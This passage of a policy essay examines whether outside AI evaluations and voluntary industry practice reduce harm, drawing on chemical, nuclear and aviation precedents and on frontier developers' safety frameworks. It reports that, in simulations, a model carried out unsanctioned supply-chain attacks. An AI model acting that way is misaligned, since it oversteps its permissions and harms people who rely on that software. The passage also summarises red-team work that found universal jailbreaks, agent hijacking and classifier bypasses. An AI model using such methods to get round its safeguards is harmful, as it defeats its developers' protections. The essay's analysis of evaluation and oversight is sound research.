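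None of this is as serious as the invented readings in Gujarat, and METR disclosed it voluntarily. But the Forum's signatories cite the same report as an early example of AEF-1 in use, so evaluators can evidently adopt a standard for independence and still make allowances for the companies involved.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026).

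The three researchers dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak says the stated problem was the way of communicating with METR, and that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

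The public evidence does not show which account is right. A company can have good reasons to control how employees share secrets, even with an evaluator it trusts. The researchers could also have broken a rule that was too strict or unclear for people who worked with outside evaluators. But other employees will decide what to tell METR based on what they think happened, and some may now say less.

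Evaluators could miss a lot if employees become even moderately less candid. Suppose five engineers know about a gap in a company's monitoring, and each has a 50% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. The evaluator will hear about it 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). If fear of dismissal reduces each engineer's chance to 10%, the evaluator will hear about it only 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), even if the company's formal terms of access stay the same.

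The Forum's conditions only partly cover this. The Forum calls for candid conversations with staff, but its protection from retaliation applies to the evaluators and not to the employees who speak to them. Before an assessment starts, developers could agree in writing on what employees may share with the evaluators and promise not to punish anyone who stays within those limits, so that employees know what they can say without risking their jobs.

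## Do companies act on what outside evaluators find?

Few AI evaluators are backed by a regulator like Gujarat's, so even a truthful evaluation reduces harm mainly when the company chooses to act on it. In November 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors published an attempt to count how often companies visibly do so.

### The Belfer Center count

For the Belfer Center study, the researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers narrowed these down in three steps:

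1. They kept adverse test results about an identifiable model or developer, if the problem might be a credible safety hazard under frontier developers' own published safety frameworks. This left 211 findings.
2. They applied criteria for significant risk, which they had set in advance. This left 179.
3. They looked for a specific and proportionate company response to each of the 179. It had to be a definite measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document the measure publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding.

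They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86.0%. The other 25 had one.

Most of the 1,120 findings dropped out at the start, but this isn't suspicious, because many evaluation results need no response, such as a finding that a model can't do something dangerous. Using the developers' own frameworks also makes the result harder to dismiss, because companies can't easily say the researchers invented the hazards.

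The researchers also documented that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%) in some way, but only one case involved binding action. This rate isn't directly comparable with the rate for companies, because it covers more findings and because a law usually takes much longer to write than a filter.

Casper also co-wrote the auditing proposal by Brundage and colleagues, and the Belfer Center study recommends formal procedures for response and follow-up, modelled on those in industries such as drugs and transport. His views don't make the count wrong, but it depends on a lot of judgement.

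The researchers conclude that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways outsiders can attribute and verify. The data don't establish the much stronger claim that companies ignore 86% of serious findings.

### Fixes that the public never hears about

Let *f* be the share of findings that companies fixed, and *p* the share of those fixes that they documented publicly with credit to the evaluator. If every documented response was a real fix, the study measured

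*f* × *p* = 25/179 ≈ 14%

If companies documented every fix, they fixed only 14% of the problems. If they documented a quarter of their fixes, they fixed 56%, and if they documented one in seven, they fixed almost all the problems. It is impossible to tell from the study which case is true without an estimate of *p*, the share of fixes that companies document.

The value of *p* is probably well below 100%, because attackers can learn where to look next from a detailed account of a fix, and crediting an outsider means admitting that the company missed something. A developer may also fix several problems at once by training a new model, without listing them.

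Xander Davies of UK AISI describes this kind of private repair in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), saying of the companies it tests, "They try to fix it, report something back to us." UK AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, so there may be many such repairs. But these attempts may not succeed, and UK AISI has some reason to speak kindly of the companies because it relies on voluntary access.

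The study also covers only published findings. If an evaluator reports a flaw privately and the company fixes it before launch, the flaw may never appear in a public report. The sample would then make companies look less responsive than they are.

Company control over publication could have the opposite effect. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, compares how developers use outside testers. Its *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that some evaluators could publish only after a company review that might lead to redactions, while for others the company supplied its own summary of the key findings. A company might use either arrangement to omit the problems it least wants to fix.

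Several coding choices could move the figure too:

- **Proportionality.** Two reasonable people could disagree about whether a new filter is a proportionate answer to a dangerous capability.
- **Counting.** A jailbreak that works on ten kinds of request could be one finding or ten. If a company left it alone, the second method would add ten failures to the total.
- **Time.** A company that learned of a problem in August 2026 had about three months to fix it and write about it before the study came out.

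These choices probably can't explain the whole result. The share of cases without a documented response would fall below half only if the researchers had misjudged at least 65 of the 154 cases (42%). The more serious uncertainty is how many problems companies fixed without announcing it, which recoding public documents can't reveal.

The 25 documented responses may not all have fixed the problem. A company can announce a specific safeguard and credit the evaluator but still leave the flaw open, so the true rate of effective repair could in principle be lower than 14%.

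### Data that would settle the question

A register of findings would make it possible to measure both *f* and *p*. Each entry would need to include the date the company learned of the problem, the affected version, what the company changed, when the change reached users, and the result of repeating the test. The public could see totals without seeing the flaws. UK AISI must already hold some of this information, since companies report back to it, and it could publish how many of its findings companies had fixed and how many of those fixes it had retested.

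The register should include findings from researchers with no ties to the developer. Longpre and colleagues argue that these researchers widen coverage and can respond quickly to new problems. A company may well treat a stranger's email differently from a government institute's report, and a register limited to official partners would not show that difference.

A cheaper option would be to check a random sample of the 154 findings against the companies' private records. An auditor who examined 50 of them could estimate the share that were quietly fixed to within about 14 percentage points, with 95% confidence. That would be precise enough to tell whether companies quietly fix most problems or ignore most of them. The embedded evaluators that Charnock and colleagues propose could do this work.

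Even complete records wouldn't prove that the evaluator caused the fix, since the company might have found the flaw itself. To estimate the evaluation's effect, researchers need to compare companies that an audit named with similar companies that it didn't name. Researchers made a similar comparison for face-analysis software in 2018.

### Face-analysis companies after a public audit

The Gender Shades audit tested how well software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) classified members of parliament as male or female from photographs. The software made few mistakes with lighter-skinned men but many with darker-skinned women.

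Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the test on the same photographs in August 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They also tested Amazon and the smaller American company Kairos, neither of which the original audit had named. The error rates for darker-skinned women were as follows.

| Company | Named in the original audit? | Error rate in the original audit | Error rate in August 2018 |
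| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. Their error rates fell overall, with the largest drop for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had highlighted. IBM improved least of the three but still did better than the two companies the audit had left out.

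This is good evidence that naming companies helped, but it isn't a controlled experiment. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos on these photographs before, so they might have been improving just as quickly from a worse start. There were only five companies, and the audit did not choose at random which ones to name.

Amazon also released an updated version of its facial analysis product after *Actionable Auditing* named the company publicly. *Saving Face* (2020) tested several commercial products on a different set of faces, and found that Amazon's and Microsoft's had smaller gaps between groups in gender classification than in the other tasks tested. The improvement therefore wasn't limited to the photographs in the original test.

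But gender classification was also the task on which researchers had publicly audited both companies. *Saving Face* suggests that outside audits may give companies a reason to improve on the tasks that auditors test, but not on others. A company's software could classify gender very well and still match the wrong person to a police photograph. If AI developers respond in the same way, they will fix a published jailbreak but neglect the weakness that made it possible.

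A company can sometimes remove the faulty feature. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) reports that independent researchers and Twitter's staff confirmed that the site's automatic photo-cropping tool favoured white faces. Twitter acknowledged the problem and stopped using the tool for most image previews. Removing a feature is more reliable than adjusting it, but few people would miss automatic cropping, and a frontier developer is unlikely to withdraw its main product so readily.

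### Fixes to frontier models in 2025 and 2026

Some outside findings about frontier models have also led to documented changes. In July 2025 the US government's CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. CAISI found two new security flaws and at first thought attackers couldn't use them, but when it combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time.

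OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company took one business day to fix flaws that CAISI had found in its agent. Under certain circumstances, the flaws would have let a skilled attacker remotely control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI had attacked the released product, so the fix protected real users. OpenAI doesn't say how often the attack worked afterwards, though it presumably almost never did if the repair was sound.

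UK AISI worked with OpenAI for longer, from May to August 2025. It attacked the company's safeguards against biological misuse, then tried again after OpenAI strengthened them. UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by fixing the product's engineering, and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or retraining its classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous content.

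According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the whole system had become substantially stronger. By the end, an attacker needed sophisticated techniques to develop a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different forbidden requests. The attempts would also have triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned the account. Such bans protect the public even when the model can still be fooled.

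Anthropic has described similar work with both institutes on its Constitutional Classifiers, a system for detecting and stopping jailbreaks. In one case, testers found they could bypass early versions by adding false notes to a prompt, and Anthropic patched the flaw. In another, they developed a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful conversations. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that this jailbreak led the company to restructure its safeguards to address the whole class of attack.

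NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, has credited these collaborations with "concrete security improvements". But its *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) refers readers to the companies' own blog posts for details, so it adds little independent evidence that the fixes worked.

Anthropic's later safeguards did well in a larger test, though the company hasn't said how much the government findings contributed to them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking a new version. None found one attack that got answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. That is a demanding definition of a safeguard failure, since an attack that worked on seven of the eight wouldn't count. A month later, UK AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks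 against the best-defended systems.

### Patching one jailbreak at a time

The difference between a patch and a redesign also matters for OpenAI's more recent models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how four private organisations attacked the safeguards for more than a month before the July launch. OpenAI says it "mitigated" all their findings before release, but gives no figures for how often the attacks worked before and after the fixes. These fixes would probably not appear in the Belfer Center count, because they came from private testing rather than a published evaluation.

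UK AISI tested the same safeguards in several rounds. In every round it found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, often within hours, and these seemed to leave the model's hacking skills intact. Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks UK AISI reported, but UK AISI still expected further testing to find similar ones.

The same document gives clear before-and-after figures, but for an attack that OpenAI found itself. OpenAI's automated search produced a universal jailbreak that got past all the safeguards and completed 10.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a test of hacking ability. After OpenAI added further protections, the same attack completed none. Companies' reports on outside findings would be far more informative if they included the same comparison.

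A simple model helps explain why UK AISI kept succeeding. Suppose a system has 100 jailbreaks that are equally easy to find, and the time needed to find one is inversely proportional to how many remain. If the company blocks five, the next attacker needs only about 5% more time (100/95 ≈ 1.05). To make the search take 40 times as long, the company would have to block about 97 or 98.

In its first Frontier AI Trends Report, UK AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that its experts needed 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the better-defended one. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the time rose from minutes to several hours.

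The developers had probably made deeper changes, since blocking jailbreaks one by one is unlikely to produce this improvement. It is unclear how much of the gain came from UK AISI's findings, because developers were also improving their defences for other reasons. Every system that UK AISI tested remained vulnerable, and protection still varied between companies. Several hours of expert work would also do little to stop a well-funded group, unless the company noticed the attempts and banned the account.

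### What the successful cases share

In each of these cases, the evaluators had identified a specific company that could make the change. Public embarrassment wasn't always necessary. The face-analysis companies had to respond to a published audit, while OpenAI and Anthropic dealt with government testers in private and published their accounts later. But a finding about "leading models" that names no company and isn't reported privately to the developer gives no particular company a reason to fix anything.

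The best cases also had a repeatable measure. Raji and Buolamwini could use the same photographs to compare error rates over time, and UK AISI could time its experts again on a new model. A general warning that a safeguard seems weak is harder to act on, because engineers can't tell when they have done enough.

Most importantly, UK AISI retested GPT-5.6. Its second and third rounds showed that a set of patches had not removed the model's wider weakness, which OpenAI's statement about mitigating each reported jailbreak could easily have obscured. A retest is most convincing when the evaluator who found the flaw runs it and adds some new attacks, so that the company can't pass by blocking only the old ones.

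These cases are not a fair sample of how companies behave. Most of the evidence on the frontier models comes from the developers, who are more likely to write about a flaw they fixed quickly than one they left open. The repairs also caused fairly little disruption. Patching a filter takes engineers' time and may annoy some customers, but none of these accounts describes a company cancelling or postponing a launch because of an outside finding. The cases are therefore weak evidence about what a developer would do if an evaluator found a problem that only a long delay could solve.

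Naming a company and using a repeatable test doesn't guarantee progress. In September 2026 UK AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Running the same simulations on the later GPT-6.2 Astra would show whether OpenAI has since reduced the problem.

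## Does industry best practice reduce harm when nobody enforces it?

An outside evaluation can lead one company to fix one problem, while best practices are meant to make all companies in an industry work more safely before anyone finds a problem. AI companies have been writing such practices for only a few years, so the better evidence comes from chemicals, nuclear power and aviation, where companies have worked together on safety for decades.

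### The chemical industry's code

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body, created the Responsible Care programme in October 1989. Five years earlier, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Every member had to adopt the programme's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices.

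The codes governed companies' practices rather than their results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but it chose its own target and could have complied by using less office paper. Each year it assessed its own progress and sent the result to the association. One board member called the association's approach to enforcement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox (2000) studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association had never expelled a member for failing to follow the codes.

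King and Lenox compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that US factories must report to the government. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Big plants and dirty branches of the industry naturally emit more, so they calculated

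relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

A plant's expected emissions depended on its number of employees and its branch of the industry. A company counted as improving if its relative emissions fell from one year to the next.

King and Lenox found no sign that members improved faster than other companies. In the simpler comparisons, members improved more slowly. When they used a stricter method that removes lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That method estimates the programme's effect only from companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. The data are therefore good evidence that the programme did not speed up members' progress on emissions, but weak evidence that it slowed it.

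Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, so the programme would have looked like a great success without the non-members for comparison. After 1990 the non-members reduced their emissions faster than before, while the members continued at roughly their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that campaigners and others may have turned their attention to the companies outside the programme.

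Companies that polluted heavily for their size and industry were also more likely to be members. King and Lenox think membership can act as a "smoke screen", because a bad company looks like a good one once both have signed the same code. After an accident, a member could also point to the code as evidence that it had not been negligent.

*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) examined accidents rather than emissions. It studied 2,963 chemical plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that taking part in Responsible Care made accidents less likely. Because companies chose whether to join, the study used differences in regulatory pressure over pollution, which affected membership but should not have affected accidents directly.

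The two results can both be right. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while much of the damage from emissions falls on other people. Companies may therefore follow good advice on accidents out of self-interest and neglect equally good advice on pollution. If AI developers behave the same way, shared practice should do more to prevent model theft and embarrassing failures than to prevent harm to people who aren't their customers.

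The chemical industry later replaced its old codes and introduced a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026), the trade body, now called the American Chemistry Council, reports a 24% reduction in the most serious category of plant safety incidents. That figure covers only members, so it has the same weakness as the 1990s fall in total emissions.

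### Nuclear inspectors from other companies

US nuclear utilities built a much stricter system after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies and in 2010 described how it worked.

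A team of about 20 people inspected each site every two years. A third of them worked for INPO permanently, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities just for that inspection. They studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site, and watched the operators deal with simulated emergencies. INPO then graded the site from 1, the best, to 5.

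Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and showed them the grade of every site. About 40% of sites had a 1, and 10 to 15% had a 3 or a 4. An executive whose site had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 would trigger a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. The other executives had reason to care, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. They sometimes lent staff to a struggling competitor.

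The grades also affected what utilities paid for insurance. Nuclear plants insure their property through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a company the industry owns jointly. It charged lower premiums to sites with top grades. A utility that left INPO would have had to prove that it had equally good oversight or risk losing its cover. In a blog post about INPO, Devanney argues that a federal liability law also made the plants "the effective insurers of each other", so each had a direct financial interest in the others' safety.

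INPO could also rely on the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). From December 1984, INPO inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. INPO was dissatisfied with the owner's response and kept pressing. Its concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown, and an industry panel that INPO convened then condemned the owner's recovery plan. Several top executives lost their jobs. INPO evidently needed the regulator's power to back its criticism, at least in this case.

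INPO has since made its routine visits more flexible and added continuous monitoring, but the main incentives remain. In its chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, INPO says it can suspend an unresponsive member and must make sure the NRC learns of any violation of federal rules that a utility hasn't reported. The joint insurer now receives copies of INPO's evaluation reports. INPO has about 375 staff, more than ten times as many as METR, and a budget of about $110 million a year.

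US nuclear reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% by the late 2000s, according to Claims Journal (2010). Emergency shutdowns and workers' exposure to radiation also fell. But INPO's contribution is hard to isolate, because every US nuclear operator is a member, which leaves no non-members for comparison, and the NRC regulated the same plants throughout. An INPO executive gave the utilities most of the credit in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

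People also disagree about why INPO works. Claims Journal credited the involvement of chief executives and tough private reviews, rather than federal authority or penalties. That may be true in an ordinary year, but an executive discussing a bad grade in a private meeting knows that the insurer and the regulator may take an interest in it too.

Newcomers to the industry may not take part in this system. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that only one of nine companies in a government programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit. The NRC also plans to reduce its inspections, partly because it thinks the industry's safety culture is strong. If INPO's success depends on a strong regulator, fewer inspections could weaken the system the NRC is relying on.

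### Aviation's accident counts and near misses

Aviation has relied more on working out what kills passengers than on grading companies. In January 1997 the airlines' trade association, Boeing and the main pilots' union formed a joint safety team, according to Bozin's *Commercial Aviation Safety Team*. A month later a White House commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years, according to Matthews's *A Stellar CAST* (2007). The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) brought industry and government together to pursue that goal.

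The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) uses accident and incident data to identify the largest risks and develops measures against them, which airlines adopt voluntarily. It weights each accident by the share of people on board who died, so two crashes that each killed half would add up to one "full planeload equivalent". CAST's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) counts 65 US airline accidents over those years, with a combined risk of 13.9 planeloads, and sorts them by cause so that airlines can see which problems matter most.

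Flying a working aircraft into the ground used to be one of the main causes of death in aviation. Manufacturers developed equipment that warns pilots about terrain ahead, and by 2009 no aircraft with a working version had had such an accident, according to AeroSafety World (2009). Few AI safeguards have such a clear record, partly because most AI harms are harder to recognise and count than plane crashes.

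The risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008, slightly more than the goal. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Out Front on Airline Safety* credits CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities", and CAST's share is hard to separate from the rest. Flying had also been getting safer for decades before CAST existed. Worldwide, a passenger's risk of death roughly halved, from one in 1.3 million in 1988–1997 to one in 2.7 million in 1998–2007, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

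If US risk would also have halved without CAST, it would have fallen from 100 in 1998 to 50 instead of 17. CAST, new US regulations and everything else specific to the country would then account for 33 points of the 83-point drop. This estimate is rough because the two measures differ and a few crashes can change the figures a lot. It still suggests that CAST deserves some credit, though much less than the headline number implies.

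Aviation also collects reports of incidents that didn't end in a crash. In the best-known US system, pilots and other staff report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA generally waives penalties for accidental violations that people report promptly. The reports give safety teams far more examples to learn from than crashes alone would. NHTSA (2016), the US road safety agency, says that voluntary reporting contributed significantly to aviation's safety record, but it doesn't estimate how many accidents the reports prevented.

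Confidential reporting is probably the easiest part of the aviation system for AI developers to copy, because companies can adopt it without agreeing on a safety standard. It requires someone outside the company whom employees trust, and protection for people who admit mistakes.

### What AI has in common with these industries

The industries differ in several ways at once, so three cases can't prove which difference mattered most.

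| Condition | Chemicals in the 1990s | Nuclear power | Aviation | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do outsiders check companies? | Not for the code | Yes, INPO and the regulator | Yes, the regulator | Sometimes, usually by invitation |
| What happens to a poor performer? | Very little from the association | Higher insurance costs, pressure from peers, possible shutdown | Action by the regulator | Mostly bad publicity |
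| Do rivals lose from one company's accident? | Yes, through reputation | Yes, through reputation and shared insurance | Yes, through passengers' trust | To some extent |
| Can people count the harm? | Emissions, yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Does a regulator stand behind the scheme? | Not behind the code | Yes | Yes, as a partner | Only to a limited extent |

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in the result. In a later summary for the Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King wrote that effective schemes draw on the threat of regulation or pressure from campaigners, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

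The National Commission views Responsible Care more favourably, crediting peer pressure from the executives of leading companies. If that pressure worked in the 1990s, its effect was too weak to show up in King and Lenox's data. The commission still concludes that self-policing can't replace government oversight, and gives an example from finance. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008, after the banks had badly misjudged the housing market, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

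Frontier AI has the advantage of involving only a few companies. INPO has 22 members, few enough that their executives can know one another and notice who is falling behind. But nuclear utilities mostly run similar plants and have traditionally competed very little, whereas AI developers compete intensely, and an inspector on loan from a rival could learn very valuable secrets. The National Commission expected oil companies to worry about trade secrets and antitrust law, both of which also limit what the Frontier Model Forum's members share.

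AI developers have some shared interest in avoiding a disaster, because one company's accident could bring strict rules for all of them. Shared insurance would make that interest much stronger, but some insurers have been moving to exclude AI-related harm altogether. No one can yet repeat King and Lenox's comparison for AI, which was possible only because the law made every large factory report its emissions.

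California's SB 53 now provides some enforcement by requiring large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. But each developer writes most of its own framework, so the law's value depends heavily on how demanding that framework is.

### The safety frameworks of nine AI companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares these frameworks. Seven outside experts graded nine companies using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. No company scored above C+ overall. The evidence ends in June 2026, before the chief executives' pledges on embedded evaluators.

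Only five of the nine companies had published a safety framework. Anthropic's framework received a B−, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C− and xAI's a D. The other four companies (DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral) received a D− or an F.

The frameworks define even the worst outcomes differently. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's threshold is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, so an accident that killed 500 people could be catastrophic by xAI's definition but not severe by OpenAI's. Anthropic's legal compliance document mentions more than 50 deaths or $1 billion, while its voluntary policy uses "catastrophic" only for much more extreme events, such as threats to human existence.

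A numerical threshold doesn't help if nothing happens when a model crosses it. xAI has some, but the reviewers thought them "effectively non-binding" because no procedure tied them to release decisions. OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's safety advisory group. The reviewers could not tell who at Google DeepMind could stop a release that its executives wanted.

The frameworks also leave out much of the harm that AI already does. The reviewers gave xAI an F for current harms, citing reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to create sexual images of others, including minors. A company could fully comply with a framework about weapons and cyberattacks and still have this problem.

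The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI and chose the reviewers, some of whom are prominent critics of the industry. It also had to assume that companies' official reports were true. Its grades are a useful guide to what companies have promised and disclosed, but they can't show whether a company with a B− causes less harm than one with a D.

### Anthropic's policy and promises that depend on rivals

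The most disputed change was to the best-graded framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pausing unilaterally if its safeguards could not keep up with its models. According to the Future of Life Institute, version 3.0 replaced this with a promise to consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors were doing. One reviewer thought the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

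By April 2026 the policy had reached version 3.2, which contains recommendations for the whole industry and less ambitious commitments for Anthropic itself. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic commits only to maintaining or improving its existing protections. Anthropic promises mainly to investigate the danger that a model might sabotage important work and to share more information about it.

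Anthropic may also justify a decision partly by comparing its models and safeguards with its competitors'. If that comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must explicitly approve the decision. The policy requires a risk report every three to six months.

There is a serious argument for taking rivals into account, because if a careful company stops while others continue, the world may get the same dangerous technology from less careful people. But every company can use this argument to excuse its own release. Suppose five companies have similar models. Any one of them would let criminals do 10 units of harm, and each further model would add 1. Each company can argue that its own release adds only 1 unit because the other four models will be available anyway, even though the five releases together would allow 14.

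The institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. OpenAI can relax its safeguards if another developer has released a similarly dangerous system without them. To do so, it must say so publicly, the overall risk of severe harm must not rise, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are better than none, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

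A promise to pause if everyone else does could still help, provided companies can verify what their rivals are doing and there is an agreed trigger for a pause. When the institute published its index, no company had promised to pause first and the proposals did not define the trigger, so every company could keep such a promise without any of them ever pausing.

Anthropic's policy is still useful because METR could dispute specific claims in the risk reports. The new version keeps this disclosure but gives up a firm commitment to stop. That may be a reasonable trade for ordinary risks, since outside criticism can lead to improvements, but it is a worse one in the rare case where the only safe choice is to delay a very profitable model.

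### Broken promises and rewritten ones

Some voluntary commitments are easy to check. Mistral signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, which ask each company to set out thresholds for intolerable risk and explain what it will do if a model reaches them. By June 2026, Mistral had not published a framework that does this.

It is harder to check whether a company has followed its framework. METR and Anthropic, for example, disagreed about whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. The institute found that thresholds are rarely numerical. Even a sincere company can interpret a vague threshold in its own favour, so disputes like this will probably be common.

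The Seoul commitments also include a promise not to develop or deploy a model if the company can't keep the model's risks below the thresholds. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta signed them too. Their weaker pause pledges are hard to reconcile with the purpose of that promise, but each company sets its own thresholds, so it may be able to say it has technically kept the promise.

A company can avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it before it becomes hard to keep. Anyone who measures compliance should therefore compare companies' behaviour with their original commitments as well as the current versions. Otherwise, a developer that drops its strictest rule could score better on compliance than one that keeps the rule and falls short of it once.

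## Does cooperation bring safer AI sooner, or only faster AI?

A company can keep a costly safety promise more easily if its rivals keep theirs. Supporters of cooperation often go further and claim that it speeds up safe innovation, so that the public gets good AI products earlier and with fewer accidents. That claim contains three predictions that researchers could test separately:

- Developers will repeat fewer of one another's mistakes.
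- Cautious customers, such as hospitals and banks, will adopt AI sooner because they trust it more.
- Developers will feel less pressure to rush, so they will test for longer before each release.

Even if all of this came true, deployment risk could still rise. If shared audits made each use of AI 30% less harmful but also doubled the number of uses, total harm would rise by 40% (0.7 × 2 = 1.4). People might reasonably accept that increase in return for twice the benefits.

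### A race between two teams

The pressure to rush has a well-known mathematical model. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The race works as follows:

1. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions).
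3. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, because precautions slow a team down.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability *µ* represents how much skill matters. When *µ* is large, the more skilful team usually wins, but when it is small, a team can easily win by skimping on safety.

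Suppose two teams have *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, and team A happens to have a capability of 1.5 while team B has 1.1. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which neither team could do better by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both take full precautions. A team that cut its safety by one percentage point would raise its chance of winning by half a point. But because it already has an even chance of winning, making its own AI more dangerous would also lower its expected success by half a point. The two effects cancel, so neither team gains by cutting safety, and A wins with no risk of disaster.

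If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of half that capability, up to a maximum of 1, so A chooses 0.75 and B chooses 0.55. A still wins, but now with a 25% chance of disaster. Weak teams take the most risk because they would probably lose otherwise.

If both capabilities are public, A knows that B is only 0.4 behind. B could overtake A by choosing a safety level more than 0.4 below A's. Because a win for A is worth nothing to B, B would do this if it still had any chance of success. To keep its lead, A has to cut its safety to 0.4, which makes the chance of disaster 60%.

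Public knowledge sometimes makes the race safer. If B's capability were only 0.3, A would know it was far ahead and could take full precautions, instead of the 0.75 it would have chosen without that knowledge. But close races are common enough here that public knowledge is worse on average. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the following chances of disaster, averaged over the teams' possible capabilities.

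| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
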